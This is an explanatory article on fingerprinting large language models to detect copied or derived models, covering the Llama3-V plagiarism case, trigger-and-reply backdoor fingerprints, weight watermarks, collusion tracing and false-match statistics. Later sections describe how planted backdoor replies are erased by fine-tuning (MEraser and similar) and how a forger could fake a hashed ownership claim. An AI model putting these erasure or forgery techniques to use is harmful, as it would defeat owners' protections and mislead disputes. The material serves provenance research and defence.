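# Fingerprinting large language models by planted responses, weight watermarks, attention-weight statistics and internal representations

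## What a model fingerprint is meant to show

Model fingerprinting is a group of techniques for finding out whether one large language model was derived from another. A language model is stored as a file of billions of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it, train it further and publish the result under a new name. An investigator who suspects this compares the suspect model with the source model it may have come from. A fingerprint is a property of the source model that the investigator looks for in the suspect model. It may be a reply the model was trained to give to a secret prompt, a message written into the weights, a statistical pattern in the weights, or the way the model represents text internally.

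*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two situations in which developers want such a check: leaks and breaches of licence. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a partner firm. In a breach of licence, someone makes small changes to an openly released model and ignores its terms, and the paper gives a model called Llama3-V as an example.

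### The Llama3-V case

In 2024, a student team released Llama3-V, a model that handles images as well as text. A Hugging Face user, pzc163, publicly accused the project of theft and reported that, apart from renamed variables, its code and configuration file matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The MiniCPM team found that it could run Llama3-V's weights in MiniCPM's code after renaming the parameters. This suggested copying, but code is public and anyone can train new weights for the same design.

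Stronger evidence came from an unannounced ability that MiniCPM's developers had trained into the model, which was reading the characters on the Tsinghua bamboo slips, texts from China's Warring States period (475–221 BC). (Some later accounts, including Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, mistakenly call them oracle-bone inscriptions, which are older.) The team had spent months scanning and labelling the characters and had not published the data, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024). Llama3-V could read them too, and on 1,000 character images the two models gave identical answers 87% of the time. The team also tested other image models built on Llama 3 and found no matching answers between them.

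Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because any two models that read an image correctly will agree. MiniCPM misread 194 of the images and Llama3-V misread 236, and 182 images were misread by both. If their errors had been independent, both would have misread only about 46 (0.194 × 0.236 × 1,000). Some excess is natural, because a smudged character is hard for any model, but this one is very large. The team also tested a copy of MiniCPM with random noise added, and it scored almost exactly as Llama3-V did. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reported that two of Llama3-V's developers, both Stanford undergraduates, apologised on 3 June 2024. The Llama3-V team withdrew the model.

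Both models started from Meta's openly released Llama 3, according to Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, so some of their weights would have been similar even if the students had done nothing wrong. A useful test had to show whether Llama3-V started from MiniCPM's further-trained version, not just whether it descended from Llama 3. Although nobody had planted the bamboo characters as a mark, they could show this because the ability to recognize them was rare and the data was private.

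### What a model contains and how developers change it

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then updates that list one layer at a time. The list as it stands after a given layer is the token's hidden state, or internal representation. After the last layer, one more matrix W turns the hidden state h into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

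p(next token | text so far) = softmax(Wh + b)

where b is a list of learned constants.

A typical layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network. In the attention part, each token draws information from the tokens before it using four learned matrices called query, key, value and output (Q, K, V and O). Multiplying a hidden state by Q gives a query, and multiplying it by K gives a key. The model compares each token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens to decide how much to take from each, and the table of these proportions is called the attention map. V supplies the content that the model mixes in those proportions, and O maps the mixture back into the hidden state. The model file stores the four matrices, which are the same for every input, but not the attention map, which changes with each input. The feed-forward network passes each token separately through a row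 of units, or neurons.

Training begins by filling a model's weight matrices with random numbers, which the computer generates from a starting number called the seed. Pretraining then adjusts these weights, often over trillions of tokens. A model is independent if its weights started from its own random numbers, and derived if they started from the source model's weights, however much its makers changed them later.

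There are many ways to derive one model from another. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Continued pretraining does the same with far more text. Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, according to *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, for instance in 8 bits instead of 32. Pruning deletes layers or neurons. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues were able to match each layer of the smaller model to its source layer in the larger one using only the weights.

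Merging combines the weights of two or more fine-tuned models, for example by averaging them. Upcycling builds a larger model from a smaller one's weights and then trains the larger model further. The larger model is usually a mixture of experts, which contains many parallel sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each token. Someone who wants to hide a copy can apply several of these changes in a row.

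Other adjustments change a model's replies without changing its weights. An operator can add hidden instructions (a system prompt), change how randomly the model picks its next token, or give it documents from a database. Any of these can affect a fingerprint that relies on replies.

### Behaviour, origin and ownership

People arguing about copied models often treat three separate questions as one: whether the two models behave alike, whether their weights share an origin, and who owns the model and what the owner permitted. For the same pair of models, the answer to one question can be yes while the answer to another is no.

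Distillation is the most common source of confusion. It means prompting one model for outputs and using them to train a different model, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate. For example, Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* was trained on 350,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, but its weights started from a variant of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It therefore reasons like DeepSeek-R1 but descends from Qwen, and its open Apache 2.0 licence is separate from both facts. According to NVIDIA, DeepSeek had built its own distilled 7B model from the same Qwen base. Comparing the weights of a distilled model like these with those of DeepSeek-R1 should find no match, which would be correct because the distilled model's weights came from Qwen.

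Weight comparisons are of limited use in the current dispute over distillation. In September 2026 the National Security Agency and two other US agencies issued an advisory that named six Chinese firms and concerned what the NSA notice calls "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American AI companies. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique but objected to coordinated extraction, misuse of accounts and attempts to get round providers' controls. Their complaint is about outputs, so knowing where the student models' weights came from does not settle it.

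Zhu and colleagues count two models trained on identical data from different random starting weights as independent, even if one learned from the other's outputs. Zhang and Goldstein do the same. Yet such models may be very hard to tell apart from their outputs. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three one-billion-parameter models on the same text in the same order, varying only the starting weights. Classifiers trained to identify which model had written a passage were right 38% to 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With six public models from different developers, whose training data also differed, the better classifier reached 85%, compared with 17% for guessing.

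The opposite case is two models that start with the same random weights but train on different data. Zhang and Goldstein count these as related. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) gives evidence that the relation lasts. It describes token preferences that depend on the seed, exist before training and remain detectable at any later stage. But neither model contains anything that the other's developer paid to train, and two teams that ran the same public code with the same seed could in principle produce such a pair by accident. "Shares an origin with" is therefore a wider relation than "derives from". It also covers siblings, such as two separate fine-tunes of Llama 2.

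Models can also behave alike for more ordinary reasons. Unrelated models often give nearly identical replies to open-ended prompts, which Zhang and Goldstein cite as a reason for caution about tests based on replies. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model that takes over a conversation from another model picks up the other's style.

Ownership depends on licences, contracts and records, which cannot be found by measuring a model. Every authorised fine-tune of Llama 2 shares weights with Llama 2 without wronging anyone. Zhu and colleagues confirmed from the weights of Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, that it derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B, but the company that suffered the leak was Mistral. A dishonest party can also present an apparent match as proof that it owns a model it did not make.

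### Planted and intrinsic fingerprints

A planted fingerprint is an identifying mark that a developer adds to a model before release to help recognize copies. For a backdoor fingerprint, the developer trains the model to give a chosen reply to a secret prompt, called the trigger. A weight watermark stores a message in the model's weights that the developer can recover with a secret key. An intrinsic fingerprint needs no preparation because it uses a property that ordinary training leaves in any model.

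*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the drawbacks of planting a fingerprint. Planting alters the model and may make it slightly worse, often takes extra training, and comes too late for a model that is already public. In return, the developer gets more deliberate evidence. With an intrinsic fingerprint, the investigator can only say that two models are more alike than chance would explain.

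Researchers disagree on what "fingerprinting" means. Xu and colleagues use it for all of these methods, which they divide into "invasive" (backdoors and weight watermarks) and "intrinsic". Shao and colleagues call both invasive kinds watermarking and keep "fingerprinting" for methods that leave the model untouched. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses the word even more narrowly, for passive patterns in the weights only. In *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticize the inconsistent terminology, noting that one group had published trigger-and-reply marking as "instructional fingerprinting" and another as "backdoor watermarking".

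From here on, "fingerprint" has the broad sense used by Xu and colleagues, and "planted" replaces their term "invasive". This sense excludes text watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's output that help people trace the text.

The investigator's access to the suspect model also matters. With white-box access, the investigator can inspect the model's weights and internal activity, as anyone can when the weights are public. With black-box access, the investigator sees only the model's replies. A company that copied a model and offers it only as an online service gives outsiders just black-box access, unless a court or a contract forces it to grant more.

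### Extraction, verification and error rates

Shao and colleagues reduce all intrinsic fingerprinting to two steps:

Extract(source model) → fingerprint

Verify(suspect model, fingerprint) → 1 or 0

Extraction produces a compact fingerprint of the source model, such as a table of statistics or a list of prompts with the model's answers. Verification checks the suspect model for the same fingerprint and returns 1 for a match. In the Llama3-V case, the fingerprint was in effect MiniCPM's answers to 1,000 images, and verification meant counting how many of those answers Llama3-V reproduced. Planted fingerprints follow the same steps, except that the developer first chooses a mark and embeds it in the model.

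Verification nearly always starts by computing a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a match. Some methods replace the raw score with a p-value, the probability that an independent model would score at least as high by chance. With either measure, the test can wrongly flag an independent model or miss a derived one. The false positive rate is the share of independent models it flags, and the true positive rate is the share of derived models it flags.

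Suppose an auditor tests a method on 4 derived and 100 independent models. The derived models score 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Of the independent models, 98 score below 0.50 and the other two score 0.86 and 0.85. With a threshold of 0.55, the auditor catches all four derived models and wrongly flags two independent ones, so the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 2%.

A common summary of such results is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The example has 400 pairs of a derived and an independent model, and the derived model scores higher in 394 of them, so the AUC is 0.985.

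Suppose the auditor will tolerate a false positive rate of at most 1%, meaning one wrong accusation among the hundred independent models. The threshold then has to rise above 0.85, and only one of the four derived models still clears it, so the true positive rate at 1% false positives is 25%. Accusations of theft are serious, so this stricter figure is often the one to look at. LeaFBench, Shao and colleagues' benchmark, gives both figures. Even 1% is lenient for a large search, because an auditor who screened 10,000 independent models at that rate would expect to accuse about 100 wrongly.

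### Different weights, same function

With white-box access, one can compare two models' weights number by number. This detects a copy that no one has tried to disguise, but it fails against anyone who knows that different sets of weights can represent the same model.

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show this. Let r(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let the network compute

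f(x) = 2·r(3x) + 5·r(−x).

The file stores this as input weights (3, −1) and output weights (2, 5). Now swap the two neurons. The input weights become (−1, 3) and the output weights (5, 2), and the network computes

f(x) = 5·r(−x) + 2·r(3x),

which is the same sum in a different order. Both versions give 12 for x = 2 and 10 for x = −2, and they agree on every other input too. Yet every number in the file has changed. Cosine similarity, a standard measure that gives 1 for two lists pointing in the same direction, is −0.6 for the two lists of input weights. A naive comparison would conclude that the networks have nothing in common.

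A function-preserving transformation changes a model's weights without changing any of its outputs. Zhu and colleagues show that in a language model's feed-forward networks, shuffling the rows of the matrices that lead into the neurons and the columns of the matrix that leads out of them in the same way leaves the output identical. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a real layer has thousands of neurons. Shuffling is the simplest such transformation. Zhang and Goldstein describe rotations of the entire hidden state, which cancel out as long as every matrix that touches the hidden state is rotated to match.

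Some transformations of a model's weights leave its replies exactly as they were. They require no training, so a copier can apply them in minutes without losing quality. They do not affect a backdoor fingerprint, because it depends only on the replies. Methods that work on the weights must either undo the transformation or use a quantity that it does not change.

The table shows what access each of the four families of methods requires, when the developer has to act, and what the investigator compares.

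| Family | Access to the suspect model | When the developer must act | What the investigator compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor fingerprints (planted) | Black-box | Before release | Replies to secret prompts, against the trained-in replies |
| Weight watermarks (planted) | White-box | Before release | The message read out with the secret key, against the message embedded |
| Attention-weight statistics and other weight comparisons (intrinsic) | White-box | No preparation needed | Weight matrices of the two models, or statistics computed from them |
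| Similarity of internal representations (intrinsic) | White-box, and both models must run | No preparation needed | Hidden states of the two models on the same inputs |

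## Backdoor fingerprints that answer a secret prompt

The idea of training a model to give a particular reply to a secret trigger comes from computer security. There, a backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model so that certain inputs produce wrong answers. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) used backdoors to mark ownership of image classifiers.

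### From image labels to free text

Adi's team took 100 abstract images and gave each one a random label, such as "automobile", from the classifier's categories. The team then trained classifiers on ordinary photographs, mixing two of the abstract images into every batch. The marked classifiers gave the assigned label for all 100 images, and their accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy was 93.4% without the mark and 93.8% with it.

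Unmarked classifiers matched the random labels roughly as often as guessing would, at 7% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 (100 categories) and 0% on ImageNet (1,000 categories). Adi and colleagues also proposed that the owner publish a cryptographic commitment, a sealed record of the images and labels, so that nobody could pick them after seeing a model.

A classifier chooses from a fixed list, so the chance of an accidental match is about one divided by the number of categories. A language model can write anything, so an accidental match with an odd reply is very unlikely, but the probability has to be measured because no simple rule gives it. The reply may also change with the operator's settings and the conversation format, and people who adopt a language model fine-tune it for purposes its developer cannot foresee.

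Triggers from earlier work held up poorly under later fine-tuning. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested two short triggers on 11 language models. They trained all of the weights to associate each trigger with its reply, then fine-tuned the models on other data. Afterwards, the rare token "cf" never produced its reply on ten of the models and produced it 6% of the time on the other. The phrase "green idea nose" worked 14% to 32% of the time. The researchers suspected that a few tokens are not enough for a model to form a lasting association.

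### Instructional Fingerprinting

Their own method uses longer triggers that look like instructions. The developer prepares ten, each with a different secret string that mixes classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens from the vocabulary. The word "FINGERPRINT" follows the string. All ten triggers have the same reply, ハリネズミ, which is Japanese for hedgehog. Users are unlikely to type such a string by accident or to guess it.

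Training a model only on gibberish could damage it, so for each trigger the developer adds five ordinary instructions with normal answers. The full training set has 60 examples. Fingerprinting a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters took less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor.

Xu, Wang and colleagues compared different training methods, including full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. To verify the fingerprint, the developer sends the triggers to the suspect model and counts the correct replies, so black-box access is enough.

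The adapter version changes only the embedding matrix and trains a small extra component (the adapter) along with it. For a token with embedding e, the adapter computes

e + eAB

where A and B are two learned matrices, much smaller together than a full-sized one would be. The developer publishes the model with its altered embeddings and keeps the adapter secret. To check a suspect model, the developer takes out its embedding matrix, attaches the secret adapter and puts both together with the remaining weights of the source model. If this reassembled model answers the triggers correctly, the suspect model counts as derived. The procedure requires white-box access.

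The 11 models had between 6 and 13 billion parameters and included versions of Llama, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-J. After fingerprinting them, the team imitated later users by fine-tuning them on instructions or conversations, producing 51 derived models. When the fingerprint had been planted with the adapter, all 51 still gave all ten replies. When it had been planted by full fine-tuning, ten of the 11 source models passed on only 32% to 44% of the replies on average, and their benchmark scores fell. Planting it by training only the embeddings preserved about as few replies and lowered the scores even more.

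The adapter's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the check discards all of the suspect model's weights except the embedding matrix, so changes anywhere else cannot make it fail. LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices, usually leaves the embeddings unchanged, and the researchers point out that verification then always succeeds. In effect, the check tests whether the suspect model's embedding matrix still resembles the published one, which an investigator with white-box access could also test by comparing the two matrices directly.

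The team then improved the full fine-tuning version by wrapping the secret string in a more natural request to decrypt a message. They also trained the model only to produce the reply, whereas the earlier version had also learned to predict the gibberish. They tested four models, fine-tuning each on three datasets. Every reply survived in 11 of the 12 cases, and 75% survived in the other. When the models chose their tokens with some randomness, as many online services do, the average success rate was between 87.5% and 100%.

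Across 24 benchmark tasks, the adapter version made a negligible difference to scores, and the improved fine-tuning raised them slightly. According to the team, scores rose because the ordinary instructions in the training mix made the models better at following instructions.

However, a model trained this way learns to give the reply to a class of odd inputs, not just to the exact triggers. Xu, Wang and colleagues made new strings by the same method and tried them on the derived models. One descendant of Llama 2-13B gave the secret reply to 35.7% of them, although many others gave it to none, and ordinary prompts never produced it.

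### Under-trained tokens as triggers

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *UTF*, found much more of this spillover in chat models. They fingerprinted four models of about 7 billion parameters with the default code for Instructional Fingerprinting and sent each 500 random strings of tokens. Vicuna-7B gave the secret reply to 83% of the strings, Llama 2-7B-Chat to 66%, AmberChat to 25% and Gemma-7B to none.

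Their alternative builds the trigger from under-trained tokens, which are vocabulary entries that rarely appeared in training. Some are placeholders that never occur in text. Such a token is never the correct next token, so training keeps lowering its score, and the rows for these tokens in the model's output matrix W come to resemble one another. To find under-trained tokens, the developer removes a component shared by all rows of W, then averages the rows of tokens known to be unused. The 2% of tokens whose rows are closest to this average by cosine distance count as under-trained.

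The trigger is a random string of 11 to 15 of these tokens, and the reply is a string of five more. Since the model has few associations with these tokens, teaching it a new association should disturb little else. Later users' fine-tuning data is also unlikely to contain the same tokens, which reduces the risk of overwriting the association.

All four models learned their fingerprint in 6 to 26 minutes. When Cai and colleagues used tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary, Vicuna and Gemma failed to learn it. Spillover also fell sharply. Random strings triggered the secret reply 5.6% of the time in Llama 2-7B-Chat, 2.8% of the time in Vicuna, and never in the other two models.

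The evidence on durability is limited because each model carried only one trigger-reply pair. Llama 2-7B-Chat still gave the reply after fine-tuning on each of four datasets. The researchers report that Vicuna and AmberChat also kept their replies, but give no such result for Gemma. An obvious countermeasure, available to anyone who has the weights, is to run the same search for under-trained tokens and block prompts that contain them. The researchers acknowledge that publishing the method makes a trigger easier to find.

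### Tying the replies to the questions with a hash

Both methods let the developer choose the reply freely, so a dishonest person could ask somebody else's model some strange questions, write down its replies, and claim to have planted the pairs long ago. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, describe a method that doesn't let the developer choose the reply.

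They use a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, but changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a better way to find a text with a chosen hash than trial and error. The developer writes a list Q of, say, ten questions and a list R of 256 short replies such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question q, the position of its reply in the list is

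position = Hash(q, Q, R) mod 256

where "mod 256" means the remainder after dividing by 256. The developer then trains the model to give these replies. In a dispute, anyone can recompute them from the two lists and compare them with what the suspect model says.

Each hash covers the question itself, all the other questions and the whole list of replies, so a forger cannot assemble a matching set one question at a time. Suppose the hash picks the model's real replies for nine of the forger's questions but not for the tenth. Replacing the tenth question changes every hash and so reassigns the replies to the other nine. All ten must match at once, and the probability of that is (1/256)¹⁰, or about one in 10²⁴.

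Russinovich and colleagues planted such sets in four models with up to 13 billion parameters, using either random tokens or rare but sensible questions. They trained each question under many system prompts and surrounded it with random tokens, to make the reply harder to suppress or erase. After training, the models gave the right replies with an average probability of 93.8% to 100%. Scores for Llama 3-8B-Instruct on six benchmarks changed by at most 1%. The largest loss in any of the four models was 6.2%, for the base version of Llama 3-8B on grade-school mathematics, and some scores rose.

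### Thousands of fingerprints in one model

Ten pairs may not last long, because every check reveals a trigger to whoever runs the suspect model, and that person can then block it. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that in the worst case a developer can use each trigger only once. More triggers also make a check more reliable when fine-tuning has erased some of the replies. A developer who distributes separately marked copies to trace leaks also needs a different set of triggers for each copy.

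Adi and colleagues noted that adding too many backdoors lowers a model's accuracy. In language models, the limit depends on the kind of trigger. Random-token triggers do little harm even in large numbers, but an operator can easily filter them out. Natural English triggers look like ordinary questions, but when Nasery and colleagues paired them with random replies, the model's performance fell markedly beyond 256 pairs. They reasoned that a random reply to a normal sentence is so improbable that the model must change a lot to learn it.

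Their solution, perinucleus sampling, uses four steps to pick replies that are unusual but still make sense.

1. Another language model writes the beginning of an ordinary English sentence, which becomes the trigger.
2. The model that is to carry the fingerprint computes a probability for every possible next token, and the developer sorts the tokens from most to least likely.
3. Starting from the top, the developer sets tokens aside until their probabilities add up to a threshold t, normally 0.8. These tokens form the nucleus.
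4. The developer picks one of the next k tokens at random, normally with k = 3, as the reply.

Suppose the most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The first three add up to 0.82 and form the nucleus, so the developer picks the reply from the other three with equal probability. In one of the paper's examples, the trigger is a sentence about proteins that breaks off after "they play a vital role". The obvious next word is "in", but the planted reply begins with "as enzymes". This method keeps a reply's probability in the original model below 0.2, and the average was 0.014. Most of the experiments used single-token replies. For a longer reply, the developer lets the model continue from the chosen token.

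Two further measures limit the damage during training. After each step, the developer moves the weights most of the way back towards the original model:

new weights = 0.25 × trained weights + 0.75 × original weights

A quarter of the training data also consists of ordinary text written by the original model.

With this method, Nasery and colleagues embedded 24,576 fingerprints in Llama 3.1-8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods allowed. They found no significant drop in the average score over six benchmarks, but they report a relative loss of about 5% in Mistral, Gemma and an instruction-tuned Llama.

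The table shows how the choice of reply and the protective measures affected Llama 3.1-8B carrying 1,024 fingerprints with English triggers. Survival is the share of fingerprint replies the model still gave after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset.

| Replies | Protective measures | Average benchmark score | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
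| Perinucleus | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Perinucleus | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

Most of the improvement comes from the replies. The protective measures raise the benchmark score but make the fingerprints easier to erase, because they keep the model close to a version that had not learned them. The share of fingerprints that survive also falls as more are added, but slowly enough that the number of survivors keeps growing. More than 60% of 8,192 fingerprints survived, or about 5,000.

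### Users who pool their copies

Giving each recipient a differently marked copy makes a new attack possible. Three recipients, for example, can run their copies on the same prompts and compare the answers. If only one copy carries a given fingerprint, its answer to the secret prompt will differ from the other two, and the group can return the majority answer or refuse to answer.

Nasery and colleagues counter this by making the sets overlap at random. The developer prepares M fingerprints and puts each one into each copy independently with probability p. Any three copies will then have some fingerprints in common. All three give the planted reply to those triggers, so the group sees no sign that anything is wrong. The scheme assumes that when all of a group's copies give the same answer, the group will return it.

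To find the source of a leak, the developer tries all M triggers. Whenever the planted reply appears, every copy that carries that fingerprint gets one point, and the developer accuses the copy with the most points. The paper's simulation used 2,048 copies and set p to 0.243. With 2,048 fingerprints, each copy carries about 498 of them (2,048 × 0.243). If one recipient acts alone, that recipient's copy should score about 498 points and any other copy about 121, because another copy shares each of those fingerprints with probability 0.243. Three colluders have only about 29 fingerprints in common (2,048 × 0.243³). With more than 2,048 fingerprints, the method still identified a colluder almost every time, against every strategy the team tried.

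The researchers also prove that enough fingerprints will expose at least one colluder, whatever strategy the group uses. For N copies, a group of at most K colluders and a permitted failure probability δ, the number needed grows in proportion to

2ᴷ × Kᴷ⁺¹ × log(N/δ)

The bound therefore grows little as copies are added, but quickly as the group of colluders gets larger. Going from two colluders to three multiplies it by about 20, and from three to four by about 25. Nasery and colleagues expect groups to stay small, since K colluders have to run K models for every question. The guarantee covers only one member of the group, so the others may go undetected.

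Russinovich and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement in which every pair of copies shares at least two fingerprints. They calculate that N copies would need N(N − 1) fingerprints, or about 4.2 million for 2,048 copies.

### The chance of a false match

A developer who gets some of the expected replies has to decide how many are enough. If an independent model matches each of n prompts with probability p, and the matches are independent of one another, the binomial formula gives the probability of exactly i matches:

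P(i matches) = C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. Take ten prompts and a 1% chance of a match on each:

- no matches: 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904382
- one match: 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ = 0.091352
- two matches: 45 × 0.01² × 0.99⁸ = 0.004152

These probabilities add up to 0.999886, which leaves 0.000114 for three or more matches. A developer who tests independent models with ten prompts each would see three or more matches about once in 9,000 tests. The result depends heavily on p and on the number of matches required.

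| Chance of a match on each prompt | At least 1 of 10 | At least 2 of 10 | At least 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 8.4 million |
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 8,800 |
| 10% | 2 in 3 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 14 |

Russinovich and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of a false match per prompt and require two matches out of ten, which gives an overall false match rate of 1 in 22,000. Their measurements support this assumption: before fingerprinting, their four models gave the chosen replies with an average probability of at most 0.05%. Perinucleus replies are designed to be plausible, so chance matches are more common. Nasery and colleagues tested other companies' unmarked models and found that the planted reply had a probability below 10% for most models and prompts. At 10%, three matches out of ten are very weak evidence, and a developer would have to require six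 to get a false match rate of about 1 in 6,800.

The formula also assumes that matching one prompt doesn't make a model more likely to match the next. There is good reason to doubt this for Instructional Fingerprinting, because its ten triggers follow one recipe and share one reply. None of the 11 models gave that reply before fingerprinting, so an accidental match is rare. But if two developers used the published code and kept its default reply, the spillover that Cai and colleagues measured suggests that one developer's model would also give that reply to many of the other's triggers.

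Suppose one independent model in 50 is like this and answers each trigger half the time, while the other 49 never do. The average chance of a match is still 1%, but three or more matches occur in about one test in 53, because the one unusual model nearly always produces them.

Developers can make the matches independent by drawing each reply separately and at random. If a developer planted "Sure" as the reply to all ten prompts, a model that always outputs "Sure" would match all ten. If a hash instead picks each reply from a list of 256, the same model matches each prompt with a probability of 1/256, independently of the others. Perinucleus sampling also makes the matches independent as long as the draws stay secret, but with only three candidates per prompt, the guaranteed upper limit on the probability of each match is 1/3.

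Large numbers make up for such a weak limit. Nasery and colleagues show that if a developer tests M fingerprints and requires m matches (more than M/k), the false positive rate is at most

exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

With k = 3, six matches out of ten give a limit of 24%, which is too high to be useful, while 60 out of 100 give about 1 in 1.5 million. The team also tested its fingerprints on 14 unmarked public models and could separate them well from marked ones with as few as ten prompts, but 14 models are too few to confirm a very low error rate.

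All of these figures assume an honest claimant. The one-in-10²⁴ chance of forging a hashed set applies to matching all ten replies, but Russinovich and colleagues require only two. A forger could ask the model several hundred questions, fill the list of 256 replies with the openings of its answers, and try different sets of ten questions until two of the hashed replies match. Each set has about a 0.07% chance of working, so around 1,500 attempts would be enough, and a computer can hash that many sets in a fraction of a second. Requiring all ten matches would stop the forger, but it would also miss any real copy that had lost a single reply. A safer remedy is to publish a commitment to the questions before releasing the model, as Adi and colleagues proposed for their images, because a forger then gets only one attempt.

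## How planted replies are lost and how newer designs respond

A check can also miss a real copy, either because the copy has lost the planted replies or because they do not reach the developer. A backdoor fingerprint depends on four conditions: the replies survive further training, they survive merging with other models, the host (whoever runs the suspect model) passes prompts and replies through unaltered, and the triggers do not stand out from ordinary prompts. Researchers have found cases where each one fails.

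### Further training

Ordinary fine-tuning data almost never contains a trigger, so nothing in it directly contradicts the planted reply. Training can still erase the reply by shifting the weights that link it to the trigger. How often this happens is unclear, since teams get opposite results with the same fingerprinting methods. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *ImF*, used Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash to plant replies in Llama 2-7B, fine-tuned the model on the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, and found that every reply survived. *CTCC* (2025) reports that no reply survived with either method on the same model and dataset.

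How firmly each team planted the replies may be part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues trained all of the weights. When they planted Chain & Hash with LoRA instead, Llama 2-7B gave only half of the planted replies before any further training, and Qwen2.5-7B gave none. A survival rate measured with one way of planting a fingerprint and one way of fine-tuning may therefore not hold for others.

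Training designed to erase fingerprints is far more effective than ordinary fine-tuning. *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on versions of Llama 2-7B, Mistral-7B and AmberChat-7B marked with Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash or the under-trained tokens of Cai and colleagues. All nine marked models gave every planted reply before the training and none afterwards. The training used fewer than 1,000 examples and required no knowledge of the triggers or replies. A planted reply is usually a narrow, memorised link between one prompt and one answer, and little else in the model depends on it, so training can break it without ruining the model.

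The damage to the models varied. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The three models that had carried Instructional Fingerprinting clearly got worse, with perplexity rising from 4.1–4.8 to 6.9–9.1. In the other six, perplexity ended lower than it had been with the fingerprint.

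Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, repeated this kind of erasure and suppressed 90% to 100% of the replies. But they needed different training settings for each kind of fingerprint, and a copier would struggle to choose them without knowing which kind a model carries. Tests of newer fingerprints have mostly been milder. For example, *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its marked models kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning on Alpaca and on ChatDoctor, a medical dataset.

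Erasure becomes easier once a trigger is public. To prove a case in court, a developer has to reveal at least one prompt and its reply, and the copier can then train that pair away or pass it on to others. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, respond by tying many pairs together with one rule and keeping part of that rule outside the model:

1. A registration authority draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows 16³² (about 3 × 10³⁸) different keys.
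2. The key determines the weights of a small separate network, the encoder, which turns a passage of text into a scrambled string.
3. The developer fine-tunes the language model to turn these strings back into the original passages. The encoder itself stays fixed and secret.
4. In a dispute, a judge picks a registered passage, encodes it, sends the string to the suspect model, and checks whether the reply resembles the passage. The judge uses a different passage each time.

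Every part of the scrambled string depends on the whole passage, so Xiong and colleagues argue that a copier can learn little about the other pairs from a few revealed ones. They simulated a copier who obtains a pair and trains the model to forget it, using three published methods. Their fingerprint survived, while Instructional Fingerprinting failed within the first few rounds. They report 100% success on 12 models with up to 13 billion parameters, against more than ten kinds of interference. Strings made with a wrong key never triggered the reply, even when the key differed from the real one in only one place.

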